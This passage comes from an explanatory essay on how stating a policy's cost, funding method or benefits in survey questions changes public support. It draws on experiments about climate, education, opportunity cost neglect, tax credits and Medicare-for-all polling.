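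Each extra dollar reduced support less at higher prices. Going from $1 to $5 lowered the chance of winning by almost 2 points per dollar, while going from $5 to $20 lowered it by about 0.7 points per dollar. A straight line through the $1 and $5 results would have predicted a fall of about 33 points at $20, nearly twice the actual fall. The researchers also point out that $20 from each of about 120 million households would raise only $2.4 billion, while vaccinating 70% of the world's population would cost an estimated $50 billion, or more than $400 per household if American households covered all of it. We can infer very little about support at $400 from support at $20, and the same problem affects climate surveys that state amounts far below what the policy would cost.

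People also treat losing income differently from missing out on a gain. Bruegel's *How sensitive are Europeans to income losses related to climate policies?* reports that Europeans would give up an increase in income to keep the EU's existing target for 2030. They supported that target with income unchanged more than a less ambitious target with higher personal income, but they were unwilling to lose income for a more ambitious one. A policy may therefore get more support when a survey describes its effect as slower income growth rather than a fall in income, even when the sums are identical.

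Support seemed more resilient in earlier American polls. In *Fairness Motivations and Tradeoffs Underlying Public Support for Government Environmental Spending*, Rasinski, Smith and Zuckerbraun (1994) reviewed the literature and noted that support for environmental protection held up in questions that set it against high taxes, high energy prices and unemployment. They linked this to the idea that people see a cleaner environment as an immediate personal gain and high energy prices as something more abstract. Respondents in the newer experiments may react more to a stated bill of $20 per household because it is concrete.

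People also weigh a policy's benefits. Fairbrother and Kudrnác (2025), in *Perceived costs and benefits and public support for climate policies*, used survey data from four European countries and found that support was more strongly linked to the benefits people expect than to the costs. They conclude that advocates should talk more about benefits. However, the study was not an experiment on wording, and people who already like a policy may be inclined to credit it with benefits. The finding is compatible with the experimental result that costs lower support. It suggests that a question that names a cost but not what the money would achieve gives people only part of what they use to decide.

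### Would people give 1% of their income?

Another approach is to ask people directly what they would pay. *Citizens Show Strong Support for Climate Policy* (Bakaki and Bernauer, 2017), a study concerned with deforestation, compared people's willingness to support a policy with their willingness to pay for it. The two had somewhat different determinants, with age, gender and trust in government, for example, affecting them differently. People who would vote for a climate policy therefore won't necessarily be willing to pay for it.

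In the best-known result of this kind, most respondents to a global survey said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change (Andre, Boneva, Chopra and Falk, *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, 2024). This looks like strong evidence that support for climate action does not disappear when the price is named.

If more than half of people say yes to giving up 1% of their income, the typical respondent's stated willingness to pay (the most they say they would give up) is at least 1% of income, which a cost-free question cannot show. For a household with £30,000 a year that is £300, five times the £60 a year in the nursery example. A share of income also allows a fairer comparison between rich and poor households than a fixed sum, although even 1% may be hard to find for somebody who spends everything on rent and food.

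But the survey cannot show how far support falls when a price is added, because that would need a second group who answered the same question without a price. It also does not show how many people would agree to give 2% or 5%, which a serious climate programme might require. Many people who say they would give 1% might vote against a carbon tax that took the same amount, since polls on taxes show that the payment method changes the answer. Respondents also did not have to pay anything if they said yes.

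### From a climate package to a tax rate

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a tax rate. The study mainly tested whether an AI system could make climate change feel more personal. The final sample was 1,654 parents with a child aged 15 or under. Some read a factual report on two possible versions of the year 2050, some read AI-written letters in the voice of a stranger living then, and some read AI-written letters in the voice of their own child. The letters increased empathy with future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy.

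The parents rated a package of eight policies on a scale from 1 to 7, and then rated each policy separately. Average support for the package was 5.76. Average support for the individual policies ranged from 6.30 for greater energy efficiency to 4.23, just above the midpoint, for a higher income tax. The researchers then told everyone that the government would have to raise income tax and cut military spending to adopt the package, and that the tax would affect their own finances. Each person used sliders, which started at the current levels, to choose the income tax rate and the military's share of the federal budget that they would support.

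| | Support for the change, from 1 to 7 | Current level | Average level chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income tax | 4.23 | 15% of income | 19.85% |
| Lower military spending | 5.20 | 16% of the federal budget | 16.69% |

On average, these parents chose to pay almost $5 more on every $100 they earn, raising their income tax by about a third. That is much more than the 1% in the global survey, even though they had just given the tax rise a lukewarm score.

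The average may not describe many of them, though. The standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, was about 14 percentage points. If nine out of ten people had left the slider close to where it started, at 15.4%, and the tenth had pushed it to 60%, the average and the spread would be almost the same. Without the median, the rate that half of respondents would go up to, these figures can't show whether most parents wanted a rise.

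The answers on military spending raise the same doubt. People clearly favoured cutting it when they rated it as a policy, but when they set its share of the budget with a slider, the average was slightly above the current share. Some may have set the slider very high, or may not have clearly understood what 16% of the budget means.

The drop from 5.76 to 4.23 is the difference between the same people's ratings of the whole package and of its least popular part. It doesn't show the effect of naming the cost, because the package already included the tax rise and the military cut, and all the texts that people had read mentioned them. The comparison does suggest that people can strongly support a package while being unsure about the part that pays for it. The ratings come from an online panel in which about two-thirds of respondents had a degree, and only from those who had read both scenarios,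 so the result may not apply to Americans in general.

### After the public has had the argument

In all these studies, people were reacting to policies they had mostly not thought about before, whereas Germany's amended Heating Law followed months of angry public debate. The law, passed in September 2023, requires new heating systems to get at least 65% of their energy from renewable sources, with start dates that depend on the size of the town. Many politicians and journalists blamed its unpopularity on poor communication.

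Dertwinkel-Kalt and Grossmann (2025), in *Public Support for Environmental Regulation*, tested that claim on German homeowners and landlords in early 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read nothing about the law, a full summary, or a shorter text that made it sound either strict or lenient. The strict text described the coming bans and fines of up to €50,000. The full summary added the subsidies, which cover at least 30% of the cost of a new system up to €10,000, and explained how much landlords could pass on to tenants. Everyone then rated how much they agreed that the law is sensible and took a 12-question quiz about it.

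People who had read the texts knew more about the law, but they were no more or less likely to support it. Even the strict text made no significant difference. How much people already favoured environmental policy did predict their support, as did characteristics such as age and income.

This seems to contradict the four-country survey, where a single clause about costs was enough to lower support. One difference is that none of the German texts stated what a household would pay for a heat pump. They gave the rules, penalties and subsidies, and the penalties and subsidies push support in opposite directions. The more important difference is probably that, after months of headlines, homeowners already knew that replacing a boiler is expensive. Those who planned to keep oil or gas heating often gave the expense as a reason. Respondents therefore consider the cost even when a question about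 the Heating Law doesn't mention it.

When a pollster tests a new regulation with and without its cost, the gap in support may therefore be temporary. As opponents publicise the price, answers to the cost-free question should move towards answers to the question that names it. Fairbrother and colleagues make a similar point about real debates, where costs get far more attention than in surveys. Their example is a 2016 European Social Survey question that found very high support for banning the sale of the least efficient household appliances but did not mention price.

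### Minimum wages and AI rules

Outside climate policy, the downside of a regulation is often a side effect that experts disagree about. A higher minimum wage, for example, might lead employers to hire fewer people. An Econlib post cites a Gallup question that asked Americans whether they would still want a higher minimum wage if it left low-paid workers with fewer jobs. According to the post, support was much lower than on the ordinary question. The post omits the percentages and whether Gallup randomly split one sample between the two wordings, so this is weaker evidence than the split-sample experiments. If the questions came from separate polls, some of the difference could be due to the date, the sample or the preceding questions.

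The Gallup wording also requires people to accept a prediction. Someone who thinks a modest increase would not eliminate any jobs has to answer about a situation they don't expect. The fall in support shows how people would feel about a minimum wage that destroyed jobs, which is useful to know if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the ordinary question is the better guide.

AI safety rules pose a further problem because people may disagree about whether the named consequence is a cost. Suppose half of a sample hears "The government should require safety tests before companies release powerful AI systems", and the other half hears the same statement with "even if that means AI develops more slowly" added. The longer version might lower support among investors and patients hoping for new medicines but raise it among people worried about AI, and these shifts could cancel out in the total.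 To find out, the pollster would have to ask everyone elsewhere in the survey whether they want AI development to speed up or slow down, then compare the effect of the wording in each group.

Comparing separate polls on AI is even riskier. Pollsters might ask one group whether they favour safety rules and ask another to choose between safety rules and faster development. Even if both groups held identical opinions, the percentages would differ because only the second question offers an alternative.

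## Why does naming a cost change the answer?

Researchers designed most of the surveys on schools, debt and climate policy to measure how far support falls when a question names a cost, not to explain the fall. Respondents may have overlooked the cost until the question named it, or thought about it but guessed wrong. They may also have assumed a different way of paying for the policy from the one the question named, in which case the two questions are about different policies.

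### A small model

Suppose a person values a programme at b pounds a year, imagines that it will cost them c pounds a year, and gives that cost a share a of the weight it deserves. When a is 0 the person ignores the cost, and when a is 1 they count all of it. They approve of the programme if

b − a·c > 0

Naming a cost can raise a, correct c, or change the proposal, which may alter both b and c. The table shows how this works for five people's answers about the 50,000 nursery places, which actually cost each household £60 a year.

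| What changes when the question names a cost | Before | After | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the £60 rises from half to full | 40 − 0.5 × 60 = 10 | 40 − 1 × 60 = −20 | Yes becomes no |
| A guess of £20 rises to £60 | 40 − 1 × 20 = 20 | 40 − 1 × 60 = −20 | Yes becomes no |
| A guess of £100 falls to £60 | 80 − 1 × 100 = −20 | 80 − 1 × 60 = 20 | No becomes yes |
| The money comes from road repairs instead of a tax | 40 − 1 × 30 = 10 | 40 − 1 × 50 = −10 | Yes becomes no |
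| Attention rises from half to full, and a guess of £120 falls to £60 | 70 − 0.5 × 120 = 10 | 70 − 1 × 60 = 10 | Yes stays yes |

The person in the fourth row had expected to pay £30 through a tax that fell mainly on high earners. They then learned that the government would instead cut road repairs, which they value at £50. The original question left open how the policy would be funded, so they had not overlooked anything or made a mistake.

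The last row shows that when support barely changes in a poll, respondents may still be making two errors that cancel out. Someone who thinks a cost is twice its real size but counts only half of it gives the same answer as someone who knows the real cost and counts all of it.

A fall in support also does not show what caused it. Suppose ten people value the nursery places at £10, £20 and so on up to £100. If they all know the cost is £60 but give it half its weight, the seven who value the places at more than £30 approve. Once they give the cost its full weight, only the four who value the places at more than £60 still approve, and support falls from 70% to 40%. Suppose instead that they give the cost its full weight but think it is £30. Seven approve at first and four approve after a pollster tells them the true cost, so the survey results would be identical.

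Anyone acting on the answers needs to know why they changed. If people had overlooked or misjudged the cost, their answer after hearing it is probably closer to their considered view. If naming the cost changed the proposal, the two answers are about different policies, so neither is a correction of the other.

Researchers can separate the explanations by choosing what to hold constant. To test attention, they remind people of a cost without telling them anything new. To test mistaken guesses, they ask people to guess the figure before revealing it, since those who guessed correctly learn nothing from it. To test whether the proposal has changed, they keep the programme and its size the same and vary only who pays or how the government pays for it.

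### Reminders that add no information

In *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (2009), Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues asked American students whether they would buy a DVD on special offer for $14.99. One group chose between buying it and not buying it. The other group had the same choice, but the option not to buy included a reminder that they could keep the money for other purchases. In the first group, 75% said they would buy the DVD, compared with 55% in the second.

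Both groups saw the price, so the reminder did not tell anyone what the DVD cost. The choice was also the same, because anyone who doesn't buy a DVD keeps the money. The remaining explanation is that the reminder drew students' attention to other uses for the money. If they had already been thinking about what else $14.99 would buy, it should have made no difference. Frederick and his co-authors called this tendency to overlook forgone alternatives unless somebody points them out "opportunity cost neglect". In a second study, a similar reminder cut the share willing to buy from 73% to 37%.

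The design is clean, but the longer option may also make refusal sound more sensible or lead students to guess which answer the researchers expect. Either effect could lower the share of buyers without changing how students think about money.

In *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, Persson and Tinghög (2020) tested decisions about government spending rather than shopping. They asked 957 people, a mix of the Swedish public and international experts on setting health care priorities, to act as policy makers and decide whether to invest in a public health programme. Those reminded that the money could fund other health programmes were 6 to 10 percentage points less likely to invest. Persson and Tinghög conclude that neglecting opportunity costs can artificially raise demand for public spending.

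Persson and Tinghög did not find the same effect in private purchases overall. When they compared age groups, younger participants behaved like the students in the DVD study, while older ones were more willing to buy after the reminder. The model can't explain the older participants' response, because in it more attention to a cost can only push an answer towards no. Perhaps the reminder made some older people feel that they could afford the purchase. But Persson and Tinghög had not planned the age comparison, so the pattern could also be due to chance.

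### The size of the effect across 39 experiments

Single experiments tend to overestimate effects, especially the small ones that made a topic famous. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, therefore used a meta-analysis to combine the results of many experiments into one estimate. They screened 1,614 articles and kept 12, which contained 39 experiments on 12,093 people in five countries. Each experiment gave separate groups equivalent choices, but made the alternative use of the money or time more obvious in one version. Some people took part in more than one experiment, so the analysis covers 14,005 observations.

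The average effect was d = 0.22. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals differ. Researchers use it to compare experiments with different scales. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If willingness to buy follows a bell curve, a d of 0.22 means that the average person who saw no reminder is more willing to buy than about 59% of those who saw one. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

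Most of these experiments recorded a choice between two options, so Maguire and colleagues compared odds. When 75% of people buy the DVD, the odds are 3 to 1. When 55% buy it, the odds are about 1.2 to 1, lower by a factor of about 2.5. Multiplying the natural logarithm of that factor by 0.55 gives a d of about 0.5. Across all 39 experiments the average factor was 1.48, which converts to the d of 0.22.

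Even that average is probably too high. Larger experiments found smaller effects, and statistical tests suggested that some experiments with weak or opposite results were missing from the analysis, although Maguire and colleagues had searched for unpublished work and included some. The experiments by Frederick's team were outliers. Without them, d falls to 0.16, the odds factor falls to 1.34, and the tests no longer show signs of missing results. The effect still appears to be real but modest, since the plausible range for the smaller d, 0.10 to 0.22, excludes zero.

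More than half of the 39 experiments were about consumer goods, and only three of the 12 articles dealt with public policy. Of those three, an unpublished Swedish study of health care rationing found no effect, Persson and Tinghög's 2020 study found a moderate one, and Aharoni and colleagues' 2018 study of criminal punishment found quite a large one. The punishment study stated what a sentence would cost the state and each taxpayer. Its 181 participants may have been learning the cost as well as thinking about it, so the study isolates the effect of attention less well than the DVD experiment does.

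Maguire and colleagues expected neglect to be stronger in public policy than in shopping, since voters don't pay for a programme out of their own pocket and may not like weighing health against money. The average effect was smaller for policy, but the difference could be due to chance. Nearly all the choices were hypothetical.

These estimates give a rough idea of how much of the fall in support for public spending a simple reminder could explain. In the eight-country European survey, dividing the odds by 1.34 or 1.48 would lower the 73% cost-free support for education spending to 67% or 65%, a fall of 6 to 8 points. Support actually fell by 19 points when the question mentioned higher taxes and by 46 when it mentioned cuts in areas such as pensions. A clause that names a tax may well hold people's attention better than a vague reminder, so attention could explain more than 8 points, but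 it seems unlikely to explain most of the 46-point fall.

This weakens an argument that Lucas (2015), in *Out of Sight, out of Mind*, built mainly on the early consumer studies. Lucas, a law professor, argues that voters overlook what government programmes displace, and that this inflates demand for spending, tax breaks and regulation and contributes to chronic budget deficits. He also argues that most polls overstate support for all three because they don't mention the alternatives. His claim about polls fits the direction of the evidence. But he also claims that support for government programmes comes more from neglect than from careful weighing of benefits and costs. That is a strong claim to base on an effect of 0.16 or 0.22. Neglect doesn't always favour bigger government either. Europeans overstated their support for cutting public debt until the question mentioned spending cuts or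 taxes.

### Telling people what the government already spends

Voters can think carefully about costs and still be badly wrong about the figures. *How information affects support for education spending* (Lergetporer, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2018) reports matching experiments in Germany and the United States in which some respondents learned how much the government currently spent on education or paid teachers. In both countries, this information reduced support for increasing education spending and teachers' salaries.

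The effect of the information depended on what people already knew. *Preferences for Education Spending*, a summary by one of the co-authors, describes the effect as substantially larger among people who had underestimated current spending. This pattern fits corrected beliefs much better than a reminder to think about money, which should have affected people about equally whether or not they already knew the figures. Few studies of policy support separate these two explanations so clearly.

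However, current spending is not quite the model's c, because learning about it can change b instead. Suppose a parent thinks a school receives £6,000 a year for each pupil and that £8,000 would be about right, so she wants more spending. If she learns that the school already gets £9,000, she no longer does. An increase would be no more expensive than before, but she now thinks the next pound would do less good, which lowers b. The same reasoning may apply across American states. An earlier version of the study by West, Woessmann and colleagues (2016), *How Information Affects Support for Education Spending*, reports that support for raising teachers' pay was lower in states that already paid more. It also reports that information about the trade-offs between uses of education money shifted people's priorities away from smaller classes and towards other uses.

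YouGov's *Budget Experiment* (2025) shows that information about current spending can also raise support. In May 2025, the polling company surveyed 1,149 American adult citizens, 58% of whom said they were not very or not at all familiar with how the government divides its budget. YouGov then showed a random half a chart of 15 federal agencies' budgets and asked everyone whether each agency's funding should rise, stay the same or fall.

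| Agency | Budget on the chart | Wanted an increase, no chart | Wanted an increase, after the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | $848 billion | 36% | 18% |
| Veterans Affairs | $129 billion | 54% | 47% |
| Health and Human Services | $127 billion | 54% | 54% |
| Education | $79 billion | 47% | 57% |
| Transportation | $25 billion | 34% | 40% |
| Commerce | $10 billion | 23% | 29% |

Support for a bigger defence budget halved, and the share who wanted to cut it rose from 15% to 39%. Support for more education spending rose by 10 points. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 7 points with samples of this size, after allowing for weighting, so only the changes for defence and education are clearly real. The share who answered "not sure" fell for all 15 agencies, which suggests the chart helped people form opinions as well as changing the ones they had.

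The chart let people compare agencies' spending without naming a price for anything. Education looked small beside a defence bar more than ten times as long. The chart had no bar for Social Security, and its $127 billion for Health and Human Services is far too little to include Medicare, so defence made up more than half of the spending shown. A chart of all federal spending would have made defence look less dominant and might have moved opinion less. YouGov did not report what people had believed about each agency beforehand, so its results cannot show whether the chart corrected mistakes or only prompted a comparison.

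Support for education spending fell among Germans and Americans who learned the current level, but rose among Americans who saw that level next to defence spending. These results are compatible because the same figure can seem high to someone who expected less and low next to a much larger one.

Foreign aid is the clearest case of people overestimating a policy's cost. IGC (2026), a research centre at Florida State University, reports that all major demographic and political groups in the United States substantially overestimate aid's share of the federal budget. In a June 2026 poll of 2,022 voters, over a third put it at about 20%, when the true figure before 2025 was about 1%. Support for aid rose from 54% to 70% after the pollsters gave them that figure, according to The Straits Times' *A year after USAID shutdown, Americans still back foreign development aid* (2026).

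Suppose a voter in the model thinks aid is worth $5 of every $100 the government spends but believes it takes $20. Subtracting the cost from the value gives 5 − 20 = −15, so she opposes aid. When she learns that it takes $1, the result becomes 5 − 1 = 4 and she supports it. Naming the real cost has raised her support, even though she values aid as much as before.

The poll does not isolate this effect, though, because the pollsters also told voters what the aid had achieved, which would raise b. The Rockefeller Foundation, which advocates for aid, also commissioned the poll. IGC more cautiously reports that many people revise their views about whether the country spends too much on aid when they hear the 1% figure, but that the changes are incomplete and political groups still disagree. Some people oppose aid because of what they think it does, and correcting their estimate of its cost doesn't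 change that view.

### The same aid as a tax credit or a payment

A government can give a family $1,000 by sending a cheque or by taking $1,000 off its tax bill, and either way has the same effect on both budgets. Clarke and Fox (2015), in *Perceptions of Taxing and Spending*, tested whether the public treats the two alike, using short questions that Google showed internet users before they could read certain web pages. Each person answered one question, and most versions received about 500 to 900 usable answers.

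Only 24% supported paying each family $1,000 a year to help with rent. Support was 34% when the question described the same help as a tax cut, with any remainder paid in cash to families who owed less than $1,000. For $1,000 to each disabled person, support was 30% as a payment and 40% as a tax credit. People were not simply unaware that poorer families would get the full sum, because the tax-cut wording included the cash remainder. Support for the rent credit barely changed when Clarke and Fox described it in less detail.

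They then asked directly about the cost of a $6 billion proposal. Some respondents read that the money would go on payments of $1,000 to each blind person, and others that it would go on cutting each blind person's taxes by $1,000. Of those who read about payments, 37% thought the plan would increase the deficit "a lot", compared with 32% of those who read about tax cuts, even though both groups saw the total. The same $6 billion seems to feel smaller as a tax cut, which means a lower a·c in the model, but we can't tell from the answers whether people gave the cost less weight or believed it less.

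That 5-point difference is unlikely to explain all of a 10-point gap in support. Clarke and Fox suggest that people also see a tax cut as letting somebody keep their own money, and a payment as a handout. For anyone who thinks this way, the tax credit is a different and better policy, so the gap reflects a change in the proposal. Clarke and Fox regard the two forms as equivalent and doubt that practical considerations, such as which agency would run the scheme more efficiently, explain much of the preference.

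People can prefer tax credits as policy without wanting one for themselves. When Clarke and Fox asked people which they would rather receive, only about one in five chose the credit, while more chose the cheque and many were indifferent. If a credit seems less costly to the government, it may also seem less valuable to the person who gets it.

Clarke and Fox also asked about the tax deduction that American homeowners can claim for mortgage interest. Support was 67.5% when the question mentioned no cost, and 56% when it mentioned that such aid costs $100 billion a year. The cost may have lowered support by reminding people that the deduction is not free or by giving them a figure much larger than they had imagined. We can't tell which from the answers, because nobody asked people to guess the cost first. The version with the cost also differed slightly in wording, calling the deduction "tax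 aid" and asking about continuing it.

The idea that governments can raise support for their policies by making costs harder to see is much older than these experiments. Economists call it fiscal illusion. Taxpayers underestimate what public services cost them because of how the government collects or spends the money, so they accept more taxation and spending than they would if the costs were clear. Stanley Surrey, the tax scholar who reportedly coined the term "tax expenditure" for spending through the tax code, complained in 1973 that such programmes went almost unexamined. By 2014 they cost the United States $1.4 trillion a year, more than 8% of national income.

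Clarke and Fox cite similar evidence from outside opinion polls. Shoppers do not fully account for sales taxes that shops add only at the till. Drivers who pay tolls electronically are less aware of them, and governments with electronic systems make more use of tolls. But benefits can be hard to see too. Many Americans who gain from tax breaks do not realise they are benefiting from a government programme, and someone who has overlooked a benefit will not defend it when a pollster names its cost. Whether a hidden cost makes people want too much government therefore depends on how much of the benefit is also hidden.

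Surrey's remedy was to publish the cost of every tax break, and the American government and most states now do so. Clarke and Fox doubt that this restrains politicians. Respondents in their survey preferred the tax credit even when they were shown its total cost, so politicians who have to publish their budgets still have a reason to move spending into the tax code.

### When the payment method makes it a different proposal

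In the European experiment on education spending, support fell 19 points when the question named taxes as the source of the money and 46 points when it named cuts. If respondents had only been reacting to the reminder that money has to come from somewhere, the two falls would have been about the same. If every payment method drew equal attention to cost, that general reminder could explain at most 19 points of the fall, and the further 27 points lost with cuts come from what people think of taxes and of cuts.

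Zacher's American survey, which varied who would pay, supports the same conclusion. So does the four-country climate survey, in which a fuel tax gained support when it came with compensation. These results can be explained without assuming that any respondent was ever confused.

Better information would therefore not reverse a fall in support caused by how a policy is paid for. For example, people who care about potholes will still care about them after a minister explains the sums more clearly.

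### When people exaggerate a cost or set it aside

The evidence so far suggests that people give costs too little weight until a question names them. But people may also give them too much. In *Opportunity cost overestimation* (2019), Weiss and Kivetz argued that this happens when people choose under a constraint that somebody else has imposed. As Maguire and colleagues summarise the reasoning, giving something up feels like a loss, and losses weigh more heavily than gains, so people may exaggerate the value of whatever the constraint makes them give up.

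Suppose somebody values new nursery places at £70 and road repairs at £60. She should choose the nurseries. But if a question tells her that she must give up the road repairs, she may feel the loss as £80, which outweighs the £70 gain, and she would say no. The largest falls in the European survey came when the question asked people to accept cuts to "areas such as pensions". Part of the 46-point drop may come from the pain of imagining a loss, and the cost-free question may have been less misleading than it looked. To measure that part, an experiment would have to ask the same people how much they value pensions when nothing is under threat, and nobody has yet run one.

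People can also give little weight to a cost that they know exactly and can see. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) asked 1,217 Swedish adults and a smaller group of international experts to compare medical treatments. In one scenario, about a thousand adults with cancer needed immediate treatment. Two treatments were identical except that 1% of patients would die from the side effects of one and nobody from the other. Participants saw the price of the riskier treatment and filled in the price at which the safer one would be equally attractive.

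Later in the same survey, respondents had to choose between the two treatments at prices they had earlier said made them equally good choices. For example, someone might have said that the safer treatment at £14 million was as good a choice as the riskier one at £10 million. Across many respondents, the choices should have split about evenly, but the public chose the safer, more expensive treatment 92% of the time and the experts chose it 84% of the time. Results were similar in a second scenario, where the risk was paralysis instead of death.

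The prominence effect is people's tendency to choose the option that is better on the feature that seems most important, or easiest to defend, even when they have judged the options equal overall. In the terms of the model, each participant's own valuation made b equal to c when a was 1, but they then chose as though a were lower, even with the cost printed beside the treatment. So people may not give a named cost full weight, and a trade-off question about health could still overstate support compared with people's own valuations.

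The result has limits. In the cancer scenario, only 660 of the 1,217 adults gave usable answers. The rest did not put a higher price on the safer treatment, and many probably refused to trade lives for money. People who chose the safer treatment may have been correcting a price they had set too low, though Persson and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the experts had experience of both tasks. The safer treatment also removed the risk entirely, which may attract people more than a reduction from 2% to 1% would.

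The experiment also shows how many people leaned towards the safer treatment, but not how strongly they preferred it. When two options are equal, even a slight preference for safety decides the choice, so a person who would pay another £100,000 for the safer treatment makes the same choice as one who would pay another £10 million. Persson and colleagues suggest that future studies measure how much more expensive the safer treatment would have to become before people switched.

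## Can a question that names costs mislead as well?

A trade-off question tells people about costs they would want to know about, but its wording still affects their answers. In a 2017 Politico/Harvard poll, 45% of Americans favoured replacing the country's health insurance system with a "single-payer system", in which the government insures everyone. Support was 66% for a "taxpayer-funded national plan like Medicare", the federal programme that mainly covers older Americans. Only the second wording mentions taxpayers, yet it got more support.

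That comparison comes from *Current and Historical Public Opinion on Medicare-for-All and Other National Health Plan* (2026) by KFF, an American health research organisation. KFF's polls are the best evidence on how much people's answers depend on which consequence a question names.

### Six claims about one health plan

*KFF Health Tracking Poll* (Kirzinger, Muñana and Brodie, 2019) surveyed 1,190 American adults by telephone in January 2019. When asked about a national plan, "sometimes called Medicare-for-all", that would give every American insurance from the government, 56% were in favour and 42% opposed. The poll then asked whether people would favour or oppose the plan if they heard it would have certain effects, and KFF's slides give the results.

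| Claim about the plan | Favour | Oppose | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 42% | +14 |
| Guarantees health insurance as a right | 71% | 27% | +45 |
| Ends premiums and reduces other costs to patients | 67% | 30% | +37 |
| Eliminates private health insurers | 37% | 58% | −21 |
| Requires most Americans to pay more tax | 37% | 60% | −23 |
| Threatens the current Medicare programme | 32% | 60% | −28 |
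| Delays some tests and treatments | 26% | 70% | −44 |

The last column is the share in favour minus the share opposed, and the +45 is a point higher than the shares imply because of rounding. Net figures make shifts look bigger because a person who changes sides counts twice. The tax claim lowered net support by 37 points but the share in favour by only 19, the same fall as in the European survey when more education spending meant higher taxes.

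KFF Health News wrote in *Americans Support 'Medicare For All' In Theory* (2019) that support "plummets when realities of paying for it are specified". But the plan would end premiums as well as raise taxes. Suppose a household pays $7,000 a year in premiums and would pay $5,000 more in tax under the new plan. It would be $2,000 better off, but a question that mentions only the tax, though accurate, would misleadingly present the plan as a $5,000 loss.

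The table also doesn't show what would happen in a real debate. Respondents predicted how they would react to each claim by itself, but in a campaign the other side would answer it.

KFF repeated the exercise in September 2026, when 66% favoured the plan, the highest share since it began asking about Medicare-for-all. Support rose to as much as three-quarters when respondents heard the claims about rights and premiums. It fell to about four in ten when they heard about the threat to Medicare, one-third with higher taxes and one in four with delays. Support on the cost-free question was 10 points higher than in January 2019, but support with higher taxes was no higher, which a politician who relied on the 66% alone would miss. KFF's polls had moved mostly online by 2025, which may account for part of the difference between the two years.

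### Which cost, how large and who pays

The writer of a trade-off question first has to choose which cost to name. In the 2019 poll, support was 11 points lower for a plan that would delay treatment than for one that would raise taxes. Supporters of a national plan accept that it needs tax money but dispute that it would cause delays. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2019), a progressive news site, complained that KFF had given only partial arguments for the plan and "deeply deceptive" ones against it. The piece is partisan, but it has a point about delays, because the poll asked people to react to a contested prediction as though it were part of the plan.

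The size of the cost also matters, as the global vaccination experiment showed when it raised the price per household from $1 to $20. The same cost can look large or small depending on how it is stated. The mortgage deduction that Clarke and Fox asked about costs $100 billion a year, or roughly $830 for each of 120 million households, or $2.30 per household per day. A writer who wanted to keep support from falling would probably choose the daily figure. People also need to know what the money buys, although they often ignore quantity when they answer price questions.

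Question writers also choose whether to specify who pays. Two and a half weeks after the KFF poll, CNN asked about a national health plan "even if this would require higher taxes". According to KFF's *Tracking Public Opinion on National Health Plan*, 54% were in favour, compared with 37% when the KFF question said that most Americans would pay more. "Higher taxes" allows people to imagine that the rich will pay, which made a large difference in Zacher's survey. This may not explain the whole 17-point gap, because KFF's respondents had already given an opinion before the tax was mentioned and may have felt invited to reconsider.

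Sometimes the payment method changes along with the policy. Becker's Payer Issues' *A new wording test on ‘Medicare for All’* reports a June 2026 poll by Tavern Research for the Searchlight Institute, in which separate groups of likely voters were each asked about one of three plans. Net support was +33 for automatic enrolment with no funding mentioned, +28 for an optional plan partly funded by members' monthly payments, and +11 for a single plan that replaced private insurance and relied on higher federal taxes. We can't attribute the 22-point gap between the first plan and the last to the tax, because the last plan also takes away people's existing insurance.

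### Benefits and the cost of doing nothing

The KFF question about higher taxes mentioned no benefit. Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, tried naming both the taxes and the benefits. It found that 65% of voters supported a national programme that would cover everyone and replace most private insurance. It then told the same voters that the plan would replace premiums with higher taxes, guarantee coverage and eliminate most charges to patients, and 63% supported it.

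That 63% is 26 points higher than the 37% the plan got in 2019 with KFF's tax claim. Some of the gap may be due to voters sticking with their first answer, and the pollster that got 63% has a reason to prefer wording that favours the plan. Still, it is hard to argue that only 37% of Americans support the plan "once they know the cost" when a question that names the same cost alongside the benefits can produce 63%.

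A question that names only the benefit is no better. Mallory Newall of the polling company Ipsos told Axios (2026) that hearing "lowering costs" is "enough for most Americans to support an initiative", even if they don't know the details.

A question that names the tax for a national health plan but not the premiums people pay now can also make the current system look free. People who reject the plan will still pay for insurance, and Becker's reports that insurers on the government-run marketplaces have proposed a median price rise of 14% for 2027.

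### Caplan's objection to the tax reminder

The final choice is whether a question that says spending increases raise taxes should also say that cuts lower them. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this at Econlib in 2008, shortly after the political scientist Larry Bartels presented a paper claiming that people in many countries want more public spending than they get. Bartels relied mainly on the ISSP question with the tax warning.

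Caplan called the wording "seriously biased". It suggests that moderate spending increases don't require higher taxes, and it doesn't say that spending cuts would lower taxes. He predicted that support for spending would fall if the question were reworded sensibly.

He found it difficult to write the better question. His best attempt reminded people that more spending means more tax and that less spending allows tax cuts, but he thought it was "still too wordy" and asked readers for help. One reader suggested a choice between higher spending with higher taxes, no change, and lower spending with lower taxes. This version is short and treats both directions alike, and it works for the budget as a whole. It doesn't work for eight separate areas, because a person may want to move money from defence to health and leave taxes alone. Another reader covered that possibility with a longer reminder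 but admitted that the answers might be harder to interpret.

A reader who worked on a government budget had a more serious objection. Governments with a deficit don't usually cut taxes when they cut spending, at least not for some years, so the symmetrical reminder may be less accurate than the one-sided original. A pollster could instead say that more spending means higher taxes or more debt, and less spending means lower taxes or less debt. But people react differently to debt and taxes, so the answers would again be harder to interpret.

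The direction of the trade may matter more than the length of the reminder. The General Social Survey's *taxspend* item asks people to choose between more social spending and a tax cut. Under another of Caplan's posts at Econlib, a reader pointed out that this implies the government can spend more without raising taxes. Another reader guessed that people might reject both more services with higher taxes and fewer services with lower taxes. The Wisconsin poll fits that guess, since large majorities opposed both cuts to services for the elderly and higher income taxes. One question could then produce a headline that the public rejects bigger government, and the other a headline that it rejects smaller government, when most people prefer what they have.

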